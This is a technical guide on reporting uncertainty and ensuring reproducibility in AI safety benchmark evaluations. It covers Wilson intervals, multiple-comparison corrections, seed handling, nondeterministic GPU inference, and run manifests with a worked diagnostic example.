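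With repeats or graded scores, the evaluator can take the difference between the systems' average scores on each item and calculate a standard error from those differences. This usually improves precision, because scores tend to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. Miller calls the gain "free" and recommends reporting the difference, its standard error and the correlation. Reruns of related prompts still need a clustered standard error.

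### Many categories and many comparisons

With ten independent categories, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses its true rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Singling out the category with the highest observed rate makes the problem worse. If the true rate is 3% in each of ten categories of 20 requests, there is a 72% chance that at least one category will have an observed rate of 10% or more. An evaluator who highlights that category will probably be reporting random variation.

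The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% error allowance by the number of intervals. Ten intervals at the 99.5% level have at least a 95% chance of all containing their true rates, if each has its nominal coverage. For one unsafe reply in 20, this widens the Wilson interval from 0.9%–23.6% to 0.5%–34.9%. For hypothesis tests, *Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

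Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A table that describes each category can use ordinary 95% intervals if the caption identifies them as uncorrected. If the evaluator selects a claim after seeing the results, such as "model B is worse on fraud", it needs a correction for all the comparisons that could have led to a similar claim. For instance, comparing 12 systems in pairs involves 66 tests, and about three would be significant at the 5% level even if all the systems were equally safe.

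A release rule that requires *every* category to pass is an exception, because it needs no correction to protect against wrongly passing a model. Suppose a model passes only if the one-sided 95% upper bound in each category is below that category's limit. A model whose true rate is above the limit in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing overall. However, a safe model has more chances to fail when there are more categories.

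### Intervals in published benchmarks

Two benchmark papers from October 2026 report intervals in different ways. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, which tests whether agents with access to email, documents and other applications pass private information to people who shouldn't have it. They ran 12 agents five times on each of 936 tasks. The main table gives 95% Wilson intervals for the share of tasks with a leak in the first run and the share with a leak in any of the five runs. Both measures have one yes-or-no result per task, so they correctly use 936 as n, not the 4,680 runs per agent.

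The lowest first-run rate was 32.5% (interval 29.6% to 35.5%), for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw had a rate of 36.9% (33.8% to 40.0%). The two intervals overlap, but Newcombe's method gives an interval of 0.1 to 8.7 points for the difference, which barely excludes zero. A paired analysis would probably narrow this interval. Allowing for related tasks would widen it, because the 936 tasks are variants of only 212 scenarios and the published intervals treat them as independent.

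The paper gives no intervals for its rates by type of information, application or law. On average across the agents, personal preferences leaked 84.7% of the time and credit-card details 17.1%. The benchmark has 2,771 protected pieces of information of 39 types, or about 71 per type. For a single agent, 12 leaks in 71 would give an interval of 9.9% to 27.3%, so small differences between types may be due to chance. The rates also come from unusually difficult tasks, since the benchmark includes only those on which another agent had already leaked information.

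Pan and colleagues report intervals for each of their five kinds of attack and for the unweighted average. They use a cluster bootstrap, which also works for the average, and resample whole test cases 10,000 times. For Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions, attacks that wrote directly to memory succeeded 20.4% of the time, with an interval of 15.3% to 25.8%. The average success rate over all five kinds was 35.2%, with an interval of 32.3% to 38.2%.

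The interval for the average is about as wide as the formula for independent categories gives. However, the 1,016 cases come from 235 scenarios, many of which appear under several kinds of attack. Resampling whole scenarios would account for this repetition and might give a wider interval.

A table from the Future of Life Institute lists scores from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, as of November 2025, without intervals or counts. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 1.00, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 and Grok-4 scored 0.92. If each reply were scored as simply safe or unsafe, 100 safe replies in 100 would give a Wilson interval of 96.3% to 100%, and 97 in 100 would give 91.5% to 99.0%.

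The difference between 1.00 and 0.97 would then come from three requests, all counting against Gemini. McNemar's test gives a probability of 25% for a split that uneven, so the data would not show that either of the other models was safer than Gemini. Grok-4's eight failures would be stronger evidence, with a probability of 0.8%.

But HELM's scores aren't strictly binary. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a Stanford page on the benchmark, explains that the recorded scores retain the judge models' intermediate ratings. A score of 0.97 could mean three fully unsafe replies or six rated 0.5. The standard error would be 1.7 points in the first case and 1.2 in the second. A score of 1.00 might also be rounded. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the scores for individual items.

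The Institute's overall score is the unweighted average of five benchmark scores, one of which measures accuracy on questions about social bias. Calculating an interval for the overall score would require combining the standard errors of all five benchmarks, using the same method as for categories.

### Error bars in charts

Developers often draw error bars of one standard error on each side of the estimate. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) argues that these bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers treat them as nearly certain to contain it. Many charts don't label the bars. Arawjo cites Anthropic charts with a caption that attributes the bars to "bootstrap sampling within problems" without specifying whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents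 can complete, is the only organisation he found that used labelled 95% intervals.

For the two systems with six and 18 unsafe replies, bars of one standard error would run from 1.8% to 4.2% and from 7.0% to 11.0%. The wide gap makes the difference look more certain than it is. When two bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for an unpaired comparison is about 0.16 if the bars show one standard error and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals. Checking whether 95% intervals overlap is therefore a cautious test, but neither kind of bar can replace an interval for the difference.

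Miller suggests putting the standard error in brackets below each score. This works well in a table because readers can combine standard errors from separate reports. For rare unsafe replies, though, going two standard errors either side of the score gives only the Wald interval, so a chart of unsafe rates should show the asymmetric Wilson intervals as error bars, with the method and confidence level in the caption.

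### Official guidance

Official guidance on reporting is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft set of voluntary practices in January 2026. One of the draft's three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. The comment period closed on 31 March. In February, summarising a separate report on statistical models, NIST warned that common approaches to reporting may fail to distinguish different kinds of performance or to quantify uncertainty accurately.

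The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft but excludes the interpretation of results, refusal testing, and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most safety benchmarks fall into the last two categories. The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

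## Setting seeds and knowing what they fix

An evaluator who sends the same 200 requests to the same model twice can get different replies, because the software draws each token at random. A seed makes those draws repeatable, but it does not fix the token probabilities, which vary slightly from run to run on most servers.

### From a seed to a token

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that computes each number from an internal state and updates that state by a fixed rule. The seed sets the starting state, so the same seed gives the same sequence every time, even though the numbers look random. In Python, the first three draws between 0 and 1 from `random.Random(42)` are always 0.6394, 0.0250 and 0.2750.

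To choose the next token, the model first computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides each logit zᵢ by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / sum of exp(zⱼ/T)

The sampler then picks one token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. A simple method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains that number.

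Suppose a model answering a harmful request has only two possible first tokens, "Sorry" with a probability of 64.0% and "Sure" with 36.0%. The sampler picks "Sorry" if its random draw is below 0.640, and the first draw from seed 42 is 0.6394. Every run with this seed will start with "Sorry" as long as the probabilities stay the same. But if a small numerical error lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 63.9%, the same draw selects "Sure". Each later token depends on all the text so far, so the rest of the reply will probably change too, even though the remaining draws are the same.

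A shift of 0.1 percentage points in a token's probability changes which token is chosen only when the random draw lands between the old and new cutoffs, about once in 1,000 draws. If the probabilities shifted by that much at every token, a 500-token reply would have a 39% chance of at least one different token.

At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling, so the seed has no effect on the text. Numerical error can then change which token is chosen only where the top two tokens have nearly equal logits.

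### Steps that need a seed

A benchmark run can contain several other random steps.

| Step | What the seed determines |
|---|---|
| Selecting items | which 200 requests come from a larger library |
| Ordering items | which requests go first, which matters if the run stops early or trials share an environment |
| Choosing examples | which worked examples appear in the prompt |
| Ordering answers | which option is A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice question |
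| Simulating a user | the random draws of a second language model that plays the user |
| Setting up an environment | the files, names and random events in a simulated office or network |
| Sampling tokens | the random draws behind the target model's reply |
| Sampling the judge model | the random draws behind a verdict, although judge models can vary even at temperature zero |
| Bootstrap resampling | which items each resample contains |

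Anyone repeating the analysis needs the bootstrap seed to get the same interval to the last digit, though the seed can't change a verdict. Wilson's formula needs no seed because it involves no random draws.

Simulated users and environments respond to what the target model does. If one token in the model's first message differs from the original run, the simulated user may answer differently, and the two conversations can diverge even though every seed is the same.

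### A separate seed for each trial

Many programs create one random number generator at the start of a run and let every trial draw from it. The numbers a trial receives then depend on how many draws came before. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 trials at once and item 7 times out. The retry takes extra numbers from the shared sequence, so every later trial gets different numbers. Even without a retry, the order in which the 20 trials draw numbers depends on network delays.

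The evaluator can avoid this by calculating a separate seed for each trial from the run's main seed, the purpose of the draw, the item's identifier and the number of the repeat:

```python
import hashlib

def derive_seed(run_seed, purpose, item_id, repeat):
    text = f"{run_seed}|{purpose}|{item_id}|{repeat}"
    digest = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).digest()
    return int.from_bytes(digest[:4], "big") % 2**31

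derive_seed(42, "target", "fraud-007", 3)
```

The third repeat of item 7 now gets the same seed regardless of the order in which trials run, and adding an item leaves the other seeds unchanged. Python's built-in `hash` function would not work here because, by default, it gives different results for the same text each time the program starts.

A retry after a network failure is the same trial, so it should reuse the same seed. If the reply is repeatable, reusing the seed also prevents a retry from replacing an unsafe reply with a safer one, a problem described in the previous section. Each new repeat has its own number and therefore its own seed.

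The same principle applies inside the server that runs the model, which processes many requests together in a *batch* and may move a request to another position between tokens. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the random number generator's state to the request instead of the position, so a request keeps its own sequence of draws when it moves.

Sending the same seed, such as 42, with every request makes the results dependent, because each reply starts from the same random draw. If each of 200 requests has a 3% chance of drawing "Sure" as its first token, and that token decides whether the model complies, then either all 200 replies start with "Sure" or none do. The average over many seeds is still 3%, but one run provides only as much information as a single trial, so a Wilson interval with n = 200 would be much too narrow. Real requests have different probabilities, which weakens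 the dependence, but using a separate seed for each request removes it.

### Why identical requests get different replies

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds away each 0.004 and ends with 1.00. If it adds the first two numbers, then the last two, and then the two subtotals, it gets 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01.

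Horace He and colleagues attribute most of the variation in language models' replies to changes in server load, which alter the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* appeared in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. It argues against a common explanation, which is that the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run language models split large sums among many parallel units, and these finish in an unpredictable order. As Willison (2025) quotes He and colleagues, computing a token usually involves no addition whose order depends on which unit finishes first.

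Batch size matters because it affects how *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide their work. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of four numbers on a GPU with two units. When a request is alone in the batch, the kernel splits its sum between the units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, each unit can take whole requests, and the sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. An identical batch would give an identical result, but someone using a hosted model can't control who else is using it.

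Horace He and colleagues generated 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. After they switched to kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

Two runs of the same prompt can match for hundreds of tokens before they differ. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then on a server with varying batches. Each reply was 512 tokens long. Typically, the first few hundred tokens matched, and some replies matched throughout, but once one token differed, the texts rarely matched again. A scorer that looks only for a refusal at the start of a reply may therefore give both versions the same score, while one that checks the details of a long answer or a series of tool calls is more likely to score them differently.

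Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the logits for identical inputs under such conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, a popular open-source server, the logits were identical to the last bit in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches, but in only 3 of 14 comparisons between a fresh computation and one that reused stored results. These figures don't show how often the text changed, since a small difference in the logits usually leaves the chosen token the same.

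Changing the GPU type, the number of GPUs, the kernel version or the number format can also change the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues exclude all of these changes from their guarantee of identical output. Someone who runs the same model weights with the same seeds on a different machine should therefore expect some replies to differ.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

The kernels that He and colleagues used are *batch-invariant*, meaning they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server, now offer modes based on this idea. These modes are slower because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch.

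Gond and colleagues measured how much deterministic output slows SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests. In normal mode, the server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 requests needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels increased the time for one generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds for a batch of 32 requests.

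Both groups propose faster methods that keep most of the ordinary kernels. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and then fill the batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, so that the kernels always divide the work the same way. This reduces the step to 32.6 milliseconds. Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed and then recompute them in groups of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, their server discards it and everything after it and continues from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Only requests that need determinism require the extra work, which suits a server that handles evaluations alongside ordinary traffic.

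A deterministic mode may work for one model but not another. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four vLLM and SGLang configurations they tested with Gemma 3 4B had mismatches. One of those vLLM configurations matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 that varied how the server split the prompt. They caution that these mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, because batch invariance doesn't cover every way a server can vary its work.

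Their own server, Vosti, has a formal proof of determinism for a fixed model and set-up, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs on only one GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes. An evaluator using any of these servers can check whether batching changes the replies by sending some items alone, then in a full batch, and comparing the results.

Deterministic inference is useful for investigating a particular unsafe reply or checking that a change to the code has not altered the results, but it does not make an estimate of the unsafe rate more precise. If the slower mode halves the number of trials an evaluator can run, the interval will be about 1.4 times as wide.

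### Seeds and temperature on hosted models

Users of a hosted model can't choose its kernels and can change only the settings that the provider offers. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists `seed` as a beta feature. OpenAI says it will make a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings, but doesn't guarantee it. The page gives a temperature range of 0 to 2 and warns that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

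OpenAI's responses can also include a `system_fingerprint`, a code that identifies the configuration of its servers. In a guide first published in November 2023, OpenAI says that replies will "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, so matching all three does not guarantee the same text. OpenAI expects its updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year, so a new fingerprint is a reason to suspect that the system has changed.

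Microsoft makes the same best-effort promise for the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. It adds that a higher limit on reply length generally makes replies less deterministic, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance to diverge. The seed setting may not last. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated, although the May 2026 reference page still describes it as a beta feature.

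According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, as of August 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that changes the temperature from its default, so an evaluator can't run them at temperature zero. The guide also says that Opus 5 reasons before it answers unless the user turns this off, whereas Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did so only on request. An evaluator who leaves reasoning at its default and changes only the model's name in the code will therefore compare Opus 5 with reasoning to an older model without it.

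When a service rejects a temperature setting, the evaluator at least knows it wasn't applied. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, ignores the setting for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An evaluator could request temperature zero, receive normal replies and publish the wrong setting. Evaluators can check for this by sending an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a short story, 20 times at temperature zero. If the replies differ within the first few words, the setting probably has no effect.

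Even if a provider doesn't accept a seed, the evaluator can seed item selection, answer order and the environment. The replies will not be repeatable, so others can check the verdicts only against the stored traces.

### Repeating one run and sampling many

Anyone who wants to repeat a run exactly should reuse its seeds, but estimating how much the result varies requires a different token seed for each repeat.

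Suppose a server is fully deterministic, every harmful request has a 3% chance of drawing an unsafe reply, and a run of 200 requests with main seed 42 gives six unsafe verdicts. Every rerun with seed 42 will also give six. This agreement is not evidence that the unsafe rate is close to 3%, because other seeds would give other counts, and fixing the seed hides that variation without reducing it.

Five runs with seed 42 would produce 1,000 verdicts but only 200 separate trials, so n in Wilson's formula would still be 200. Repeats with different seeds do add information, within the limits described earlier for trials of the same item.

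Reusing the seeds for item selection and environments helps when comparing two systems, because both then face the same tasks, which allows a paired analysis. Reusing the token seeds helps much less, because different models assign different probabilities to tokens, and the same random draw can therefore select different tokens in each.

Settings that make a score more stable can also change it, as *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) shows. The study tested six models on two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and the other with 5,760. Each set was run up to 30 times with default settings, and again with temperature zero and, where the model accepted one, seed 123. No combination of settings made every model repeat its answers exactly. With a fixed seed, only a small Llama 3 model running on a Mac always did. Blackwell and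 colleagues suggest that it was consistent because it did not run on a distributed cloud system. Its requests were also not batched with those of other users.

With temperature zero and a fixed seed, three repeats were usually enough to narrow the 95% *prediction interval* to a width of one percentage point. This interval is a range for the average score over the same number of future runs on the same questions, so it leaves out uncertainty about other questions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the new settings also raised the score on the larger set from 55% to 59%. Scores under these settings are more stable, but they don't measure how a model behaves at its default settings.

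The company hosting the model also affected the score. Over 90 runs of the smaller set, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 83.3% on Microsoft's service and 84.0% on OpenAI's. The gap is less than one question in 100, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013).

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

The most direct evidence on seeds in safety benchmarks comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025). Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five seeds (42 to 46), which produced 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

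A prompt counted as a "flip" if its 20 replies did not all receive the same label. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, flip rates ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen3 8B. A change from refusal to partial compliance also counts as a flip, although the abstract describes flips as prompts that the model refuses in some configurations and complies with in others. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. A flip rate of 27.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model sometimes gave dangerous instructions for more than a quarter of the prompts.

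The flip rate depended on the judge model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% when Llama 3.1 70B assigned the labels and 27.3% when Claude did. Larsen's abstract says the two judges agreed on 91.7% of replies, but the body of the paper gives 89.0%, and the table of their labels supports the lower figure.

The flip rates for each model also combine the effects of seeds and temperatures. In an analysis by temperature, 9.5% of prompts flipped at temperature zero and 19.6% at temperature one. At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, so the five seeds can't explain the 9.5%. Larsen suggests that numerical differences on the GPU may be responsible. The judge model also ran at temperature zero, and similar differences in its computations could have changed some labels.

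Larsen then compared smaller samples with the majority label of all 20 replies to each prompt. A single reply matched that label 92.4% of the time, and the majority label of three replies matched it 95.0% of the time. On this basis, Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt and calls single-shot evaluation unreliable.

That recommendation applies to labelling individual prompts. An unsafe rate based on one trial per prompt can still be reliable, because errors in the two directions partly cancel and the Wilson interval already allows for randomness in the replies. A majority vote can bias the rate. If every prompt has a 10% chance of drawing an unsafe reply, single trials give a rate of 10% on average, but a majority vote over three trials labels only 2.8% of prompts unsafe, and this falls towards zero with many more trials. Averaging the verdicts avoids this bias.

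The study covers only small models, so its flip rates may not apply to larger ones. It still shows that a model that refuses a prompt once, even at temperature zero, may not always refuse it.

### Declaring seeds before the run

If different seeds give different unsafe rates, a developer can run several and publish the best one. Suppose again that each of 200 requests has a 3% chance of an unsafe reply, and the developer tries ten seeds. The lowest count of unsafe replies will be three or fewer about 80% of the time, and the lowest rate will average 1.3%. The chance that the whole Wilson interval lies below the true rate is 1.6% for a single run and 15% for the best of ten.

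Choosing among seeds can have a larger effect when a test has a pass mark. An earlier section described a test that a model passes if it gives no unsafe replies in 299 trials. A model with a true unsafe-reply rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing. If every request carries the same risk and the developer can choose the best of ten seeds, that chance rises to 40%.

Changing the token seed helps a dishonest developer less when a few requests always draw an unsafe reply and the others never do. The developer would do better to change the seed for selecting items, because a different selection may leave out the troublesome requests. A researcher can also favor some seeds unintentionally, by looking for a fault and rerunning with a new seed when the rate of unsafe replies is surprisingly high, but accepting a surprisingly low rate without checking.

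To prevent selective reporting, the evaluator should write down the main seed, the rule for deriving the others and the number of runs in a dated document that can't be changed unnoticed. This should happen before the first trial. The results should then include every run, with a reason for any that the evaluator stopped or repeated. Since a developer could try seeds in private and then declare the best one, an outside party can choose the main seed once the code and items are final. The seed could also come from a public lottery draw held after the code and items are final.

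Hosted models without a seed setting allow the same abuse, because a developer can rerun the benchmark until the rate looks good. Without a token-sampling seed to declare, the developer has to commit in advance to the number of runs and the rule for combining them.

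## Recording the configuration and code version

Seeds are only one part of the run manifest. The evaluator's program should write the manifest, because a person who fills it in afterwards may record the settings they meant to use rather than the ones they used.

### What each field is for

Several fields hold a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore compare hashes to check that they have the same dataset or prompt.

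| Field | What to record | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | provider, exact name requested, name returned, server fingerprint | a general name starts pointing to a newer model |
| Date | start and end times | nobody can tell whether the run came before or after a provider's update |
| System prompt | full text and hash | a small change in wording alters how often the model refuses |
| Sampling settings | values in the request as sent, with unset ones marked "omitted" | a library drops or replaces a setting |
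| Tools and limits | tool definitions; limits on tokens, turns and time; retry rule | an agent runs out of turns before doing anything unsafe and looks safer |
| Dataset | source, version and hash | the dataset's authors correct or remove items |
| Items | an identifier and a hash for each | two runs use the same identifier for different items |
| Seeds | main seed and the rule for deriving the others | a rerun selects or orders items differently |
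| Scorer | code version, cut-offs, rule for repeats; name, prompt and settings of any judge model | a new judge model changes the verdicts on identical replies |
| Packages | exact version of every software package | an update changes the data or the prompts |
| Container | digest of the image | system libraries differ |
| Hardware | GPU type and number, number format, serving software | numerical differences change some replies |

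Omitting one field from the record can make a reproduction fail. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, on three open models and compared the results with the published records item by item. For a benchmark that asks whether two product listings describe the same product, the old and new runs used the same input files, recipe and seed. All 1,000 item identifiers matched, but the two runs had no items in common. A newer version of pandas, a data-handling package, had changed the order of the rows before the seeded draw, so the same seed selected different products. Only hashes of the items' contents revealed the mismatch.

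On a reasoning benchmark, one model's published replies were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. The original run had left the model's host unspecified, and HELM had apparently sent the requests to the hosting company Together.ai. The replies began with a line break, which the recipe treated as the signal to stop, so the software discarded all the text. On a safety benchmark, an empty reply, like a garbled one, can be scored as safe.

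A third benchmark's recipe specified five outputs per request, but the published file contained only one. The evaluator should therefore save a few complete requests and responses to check that the settings in the manifest took effect.

### Why a Git commit is not enough

Most evaluators keep their code in Git, which gives each saved version, or *commit*, an identifier. The identifier specifies the saved code exactly, but four other things can change while the commit stays the same.

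The evaluator may have edited files without committing them. The code may also require a package without specifying a version, in which case a later installation fetches a newer one. A *lockfile*, which lists the exact version of every package, prevents this if the evaluator installs from it.

Datasets are often stored on a remote server, and the code may download whichever version is current. Inspect Evals is a collection of benchmarks that run in Inspect. Its *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends requesting a dataset by commit instead of by a branch name such as `main`, which points to a different version after the branch is updated.

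If a request leaves out a setting, the provider chooses its value and can change that value at any time. Recording the setting as "omitted" is more accurate than copying the default from the provider's documentation, which may be out of date.

The simplest way to handle uncommitted changes is to commit everything to a temporary branch before the run. Otherwise, these commands save the changes when run from the repository's top folder:

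```bash
out=../run-records/01 && mkdir -p "$out"
git rev-parse HEAD > "$out/commit.txt"
git diff --binary HEAD > "$out/changes.patch"
git ls-files --others --exclude-standard -z |
  tar -czf "$out/untracked.tar.gz" --null -T -
```

The second command saves the commit's identifier, the third saves edits made to files that Git tracks, and the last saves new files. To restore the code, another person checks out the commit, applies the patch with `git apply` and unpacks the archive. The commands skip files that Git is configured to ignore, which usually keeps passwords out of the record but also leaves out any ignored settings file that affected the run.

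A *container* packages the code with its libraries and most of an operating system. The manifest should give the container image's *digest*, a hash of its contents, because a label such as `latest` can later refer to a different image. The container doesn't include the GPU or its driver, and if the model is hosted, it doesn't include the model or the software that serves it.

### What evaluation software stores

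Evaluation software already records much of the information a manifest needs. The table compares Inspect (as described in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*), EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness (as described in its *Entry Points*), and HELM (based on the output files listed by CRFM, the Stanford centre that develops it).

| | Inspect | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | repository, commit, flag for uncommitted changes | commit | not listed |
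| Software | package versions | environment details | not listed |
| Data | location, item identifiers, whether shuffled | location, hashes for each item | the inputs themselves |
| Settings | model settings, limits, changes during the run | changes to the task's defaults, four seeds, batch size, device | specification of the task, prompts and metrics |
| Exchanges | messages, tool calls, final state | inputs and outputs for each item | every request and response |

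Inspect has the fullest record, but it only flags that uncommitted changes existed and has no field for a dataset hash, so the evaluator has to save the changes and the hash separately. The `model_fallbacks` field lists any calls in a trial that fell back to another model. The evaluator should check it before attributing every verdict to the target model.

By default, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, along with any calls that fail. The option `--log-model-api` keeps them all. A few lines of Python print the fields that most often explain a difference:

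```python
from inspect_ai.log import read_eval_log, effective_generate_config

log = read_eval_log("logs/run.eval", header_only=True)
print(log.eval.model, log.eval.revision, log.eval.packages)
print(effective_generate_config(log))  # includes changes made during the run
```

Inspect can export a run's settings with `inspect log export-config` and start a new run from them with `inspect eval --run-config`. Anyone repeating the run still needs the same code, packages and data. Inspect's retry command runs code referenced in the log, so UK AISI advises retrying only trusted logs.

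In lm-evaluation-harness, the `use_cache` setting reuses stored replies, so a rerun can match the original perfectly without calling the model. If an evaluator sends each item several times, only the first reply counts towards the score by default, according to the harness's scoring guide. Running 200 requests five times would then give 200 scored trials, not 1,000.

HELM usefully stores every exchange, and anyone can inspect the published ones. But in the pandas example the package record was missing, so Batzner and colleagues had to rebuild an environment from the period of the original run to recover that run's items.

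### A shared format for results

The choice of evaluation software can change a score. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in HELM and 48.8 in lm-evaluation-harness. To make such differences visible, they propose a common file format called Every Eval Ever, with converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched the format in February 2026. Evaluators can also send a record to Hugging Face, where the score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record (EvalEval Coalition, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*).

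Each record has a main file for the run and an optional second file with one line per item. The main file must identify the source of the result, the evaluation software, the model and the scores. Sampling settings and the date of the run are optional. Leaving them optional lets the project include old results from papers and leaderboards, but a valid record may lack most of what a rerun needs. Averaged over the 31 source formats in the collection, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% named the company or service that ran the model.

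The format (version 0.2.2) has no top-level field for a Git commit, a container or hardware. An evaluator can put these in the free-form `additional_details` fields, or publish the manifest alongside the record.

### Diagnosing a count of 14 in 200

A manifest for the run with six unsafe replies in 200 could look like this, with shortened hashes:

```yaml
started: 2026-09-14T09:02:11Z
finished: 2026-09-14T09:31:40Z
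target:
  provider: ExampleAI
  model_requested: example-model-2026-08-01
  model_returned: example-model-2026-08-01
  fingerprint: fp_51c0
request:
  system_prompt_sha256: 8d1f...
  temperature: 1.0
  top_p: omitted
  max_tokens: 1024
  tools: none
dataset:
  version: 4be7a02
  sha256: c93e...
  items: items.csv          # 200 identifiers and hashes
seeds:
  main: 42
  rule: derive_seed         # one seed per trial
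scorer:
  version: 1.2.0
  judge_model: none
code:
  commit: 7fa3d19
  modified: true
  patch_sha256: 20b6...
environment:
  lockfile_sha256: e471...
  container: sha256:5a9c...
  server_hardware: unknown
result:
  attempts: 200
  scored: 200
  unsafe: 6
```

Three weeks later, a colleague checks out the same commit, runs the benchmark again and gets 14 unsafe replies in 200. Before looking for a cause, they should check whether chance could explain the increase. Five of the six requests that drew an unsafe reply the first time did so again, and nine others did so for the first time. The verdict therefore changed on ten requests, nine from safe to unsafe and one from unsafe to safe. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 2.1% of the time, so it is worth looking for a cause, although chance remains a possible explanation.

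The colleague starts with the fields that determine whether the counts are comparable, then moves on to those that affect the replies:

1. Both runs have 200 attempts and 200 verdicts, and the hashes of all 200 items match. Missing verdicts and changed items are therefore not the cause.
2. The scorer's version is the same. Running it on both sets of traces gives 6 and 14 again, so the difference lies in the replies.
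3. The model's name is the same, but the fingerprint has changed from `fp_51c0` to `fp_77d2`. The provider may have altered the model or its servers.
4. The temperature and other settings match, but the hash of the system prompt doesn't.
5. The commit is the same, but the first manifest has `modified: true` and the second has `modified: false`. The saved patch adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to refuse requests that could help someone commit a crime. The colleague's copy of the code never had that sentence.

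The missing sentence and the provider's update are now both possible causes. To separate them, the colleague runs all 200 requests with and without the patch on the same day, alternating between the two versions. If the rate is about 3% with the sentence and 7% without it, the sentence explains the difference. If the rate is about 7% in both versions, the update is the likelier cause. Each request may need several repeats, because a single run of each version could easily be inconclusive.

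Rerunning only the nine newly unsafe requests would be quicker but misleading. The colleague would be choosing them because they had just drawn unsafe replies, and some would probably draw safe replies next time even if nothing changed.

### When a hosted model changes or disappears

In the example, the colleague can restore the system prompt but not the old server configuration. If the provider withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can run it again, even with a complete manifest.

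Once a model is no longer available, others can still recompute the statistics, rescore the traces and read the replies. They can also run the same items on the model's successor, but they would be measuring a different model. They can't add trials to narrow the interval, try new items or test whether a different system prompt would have changed the rate.

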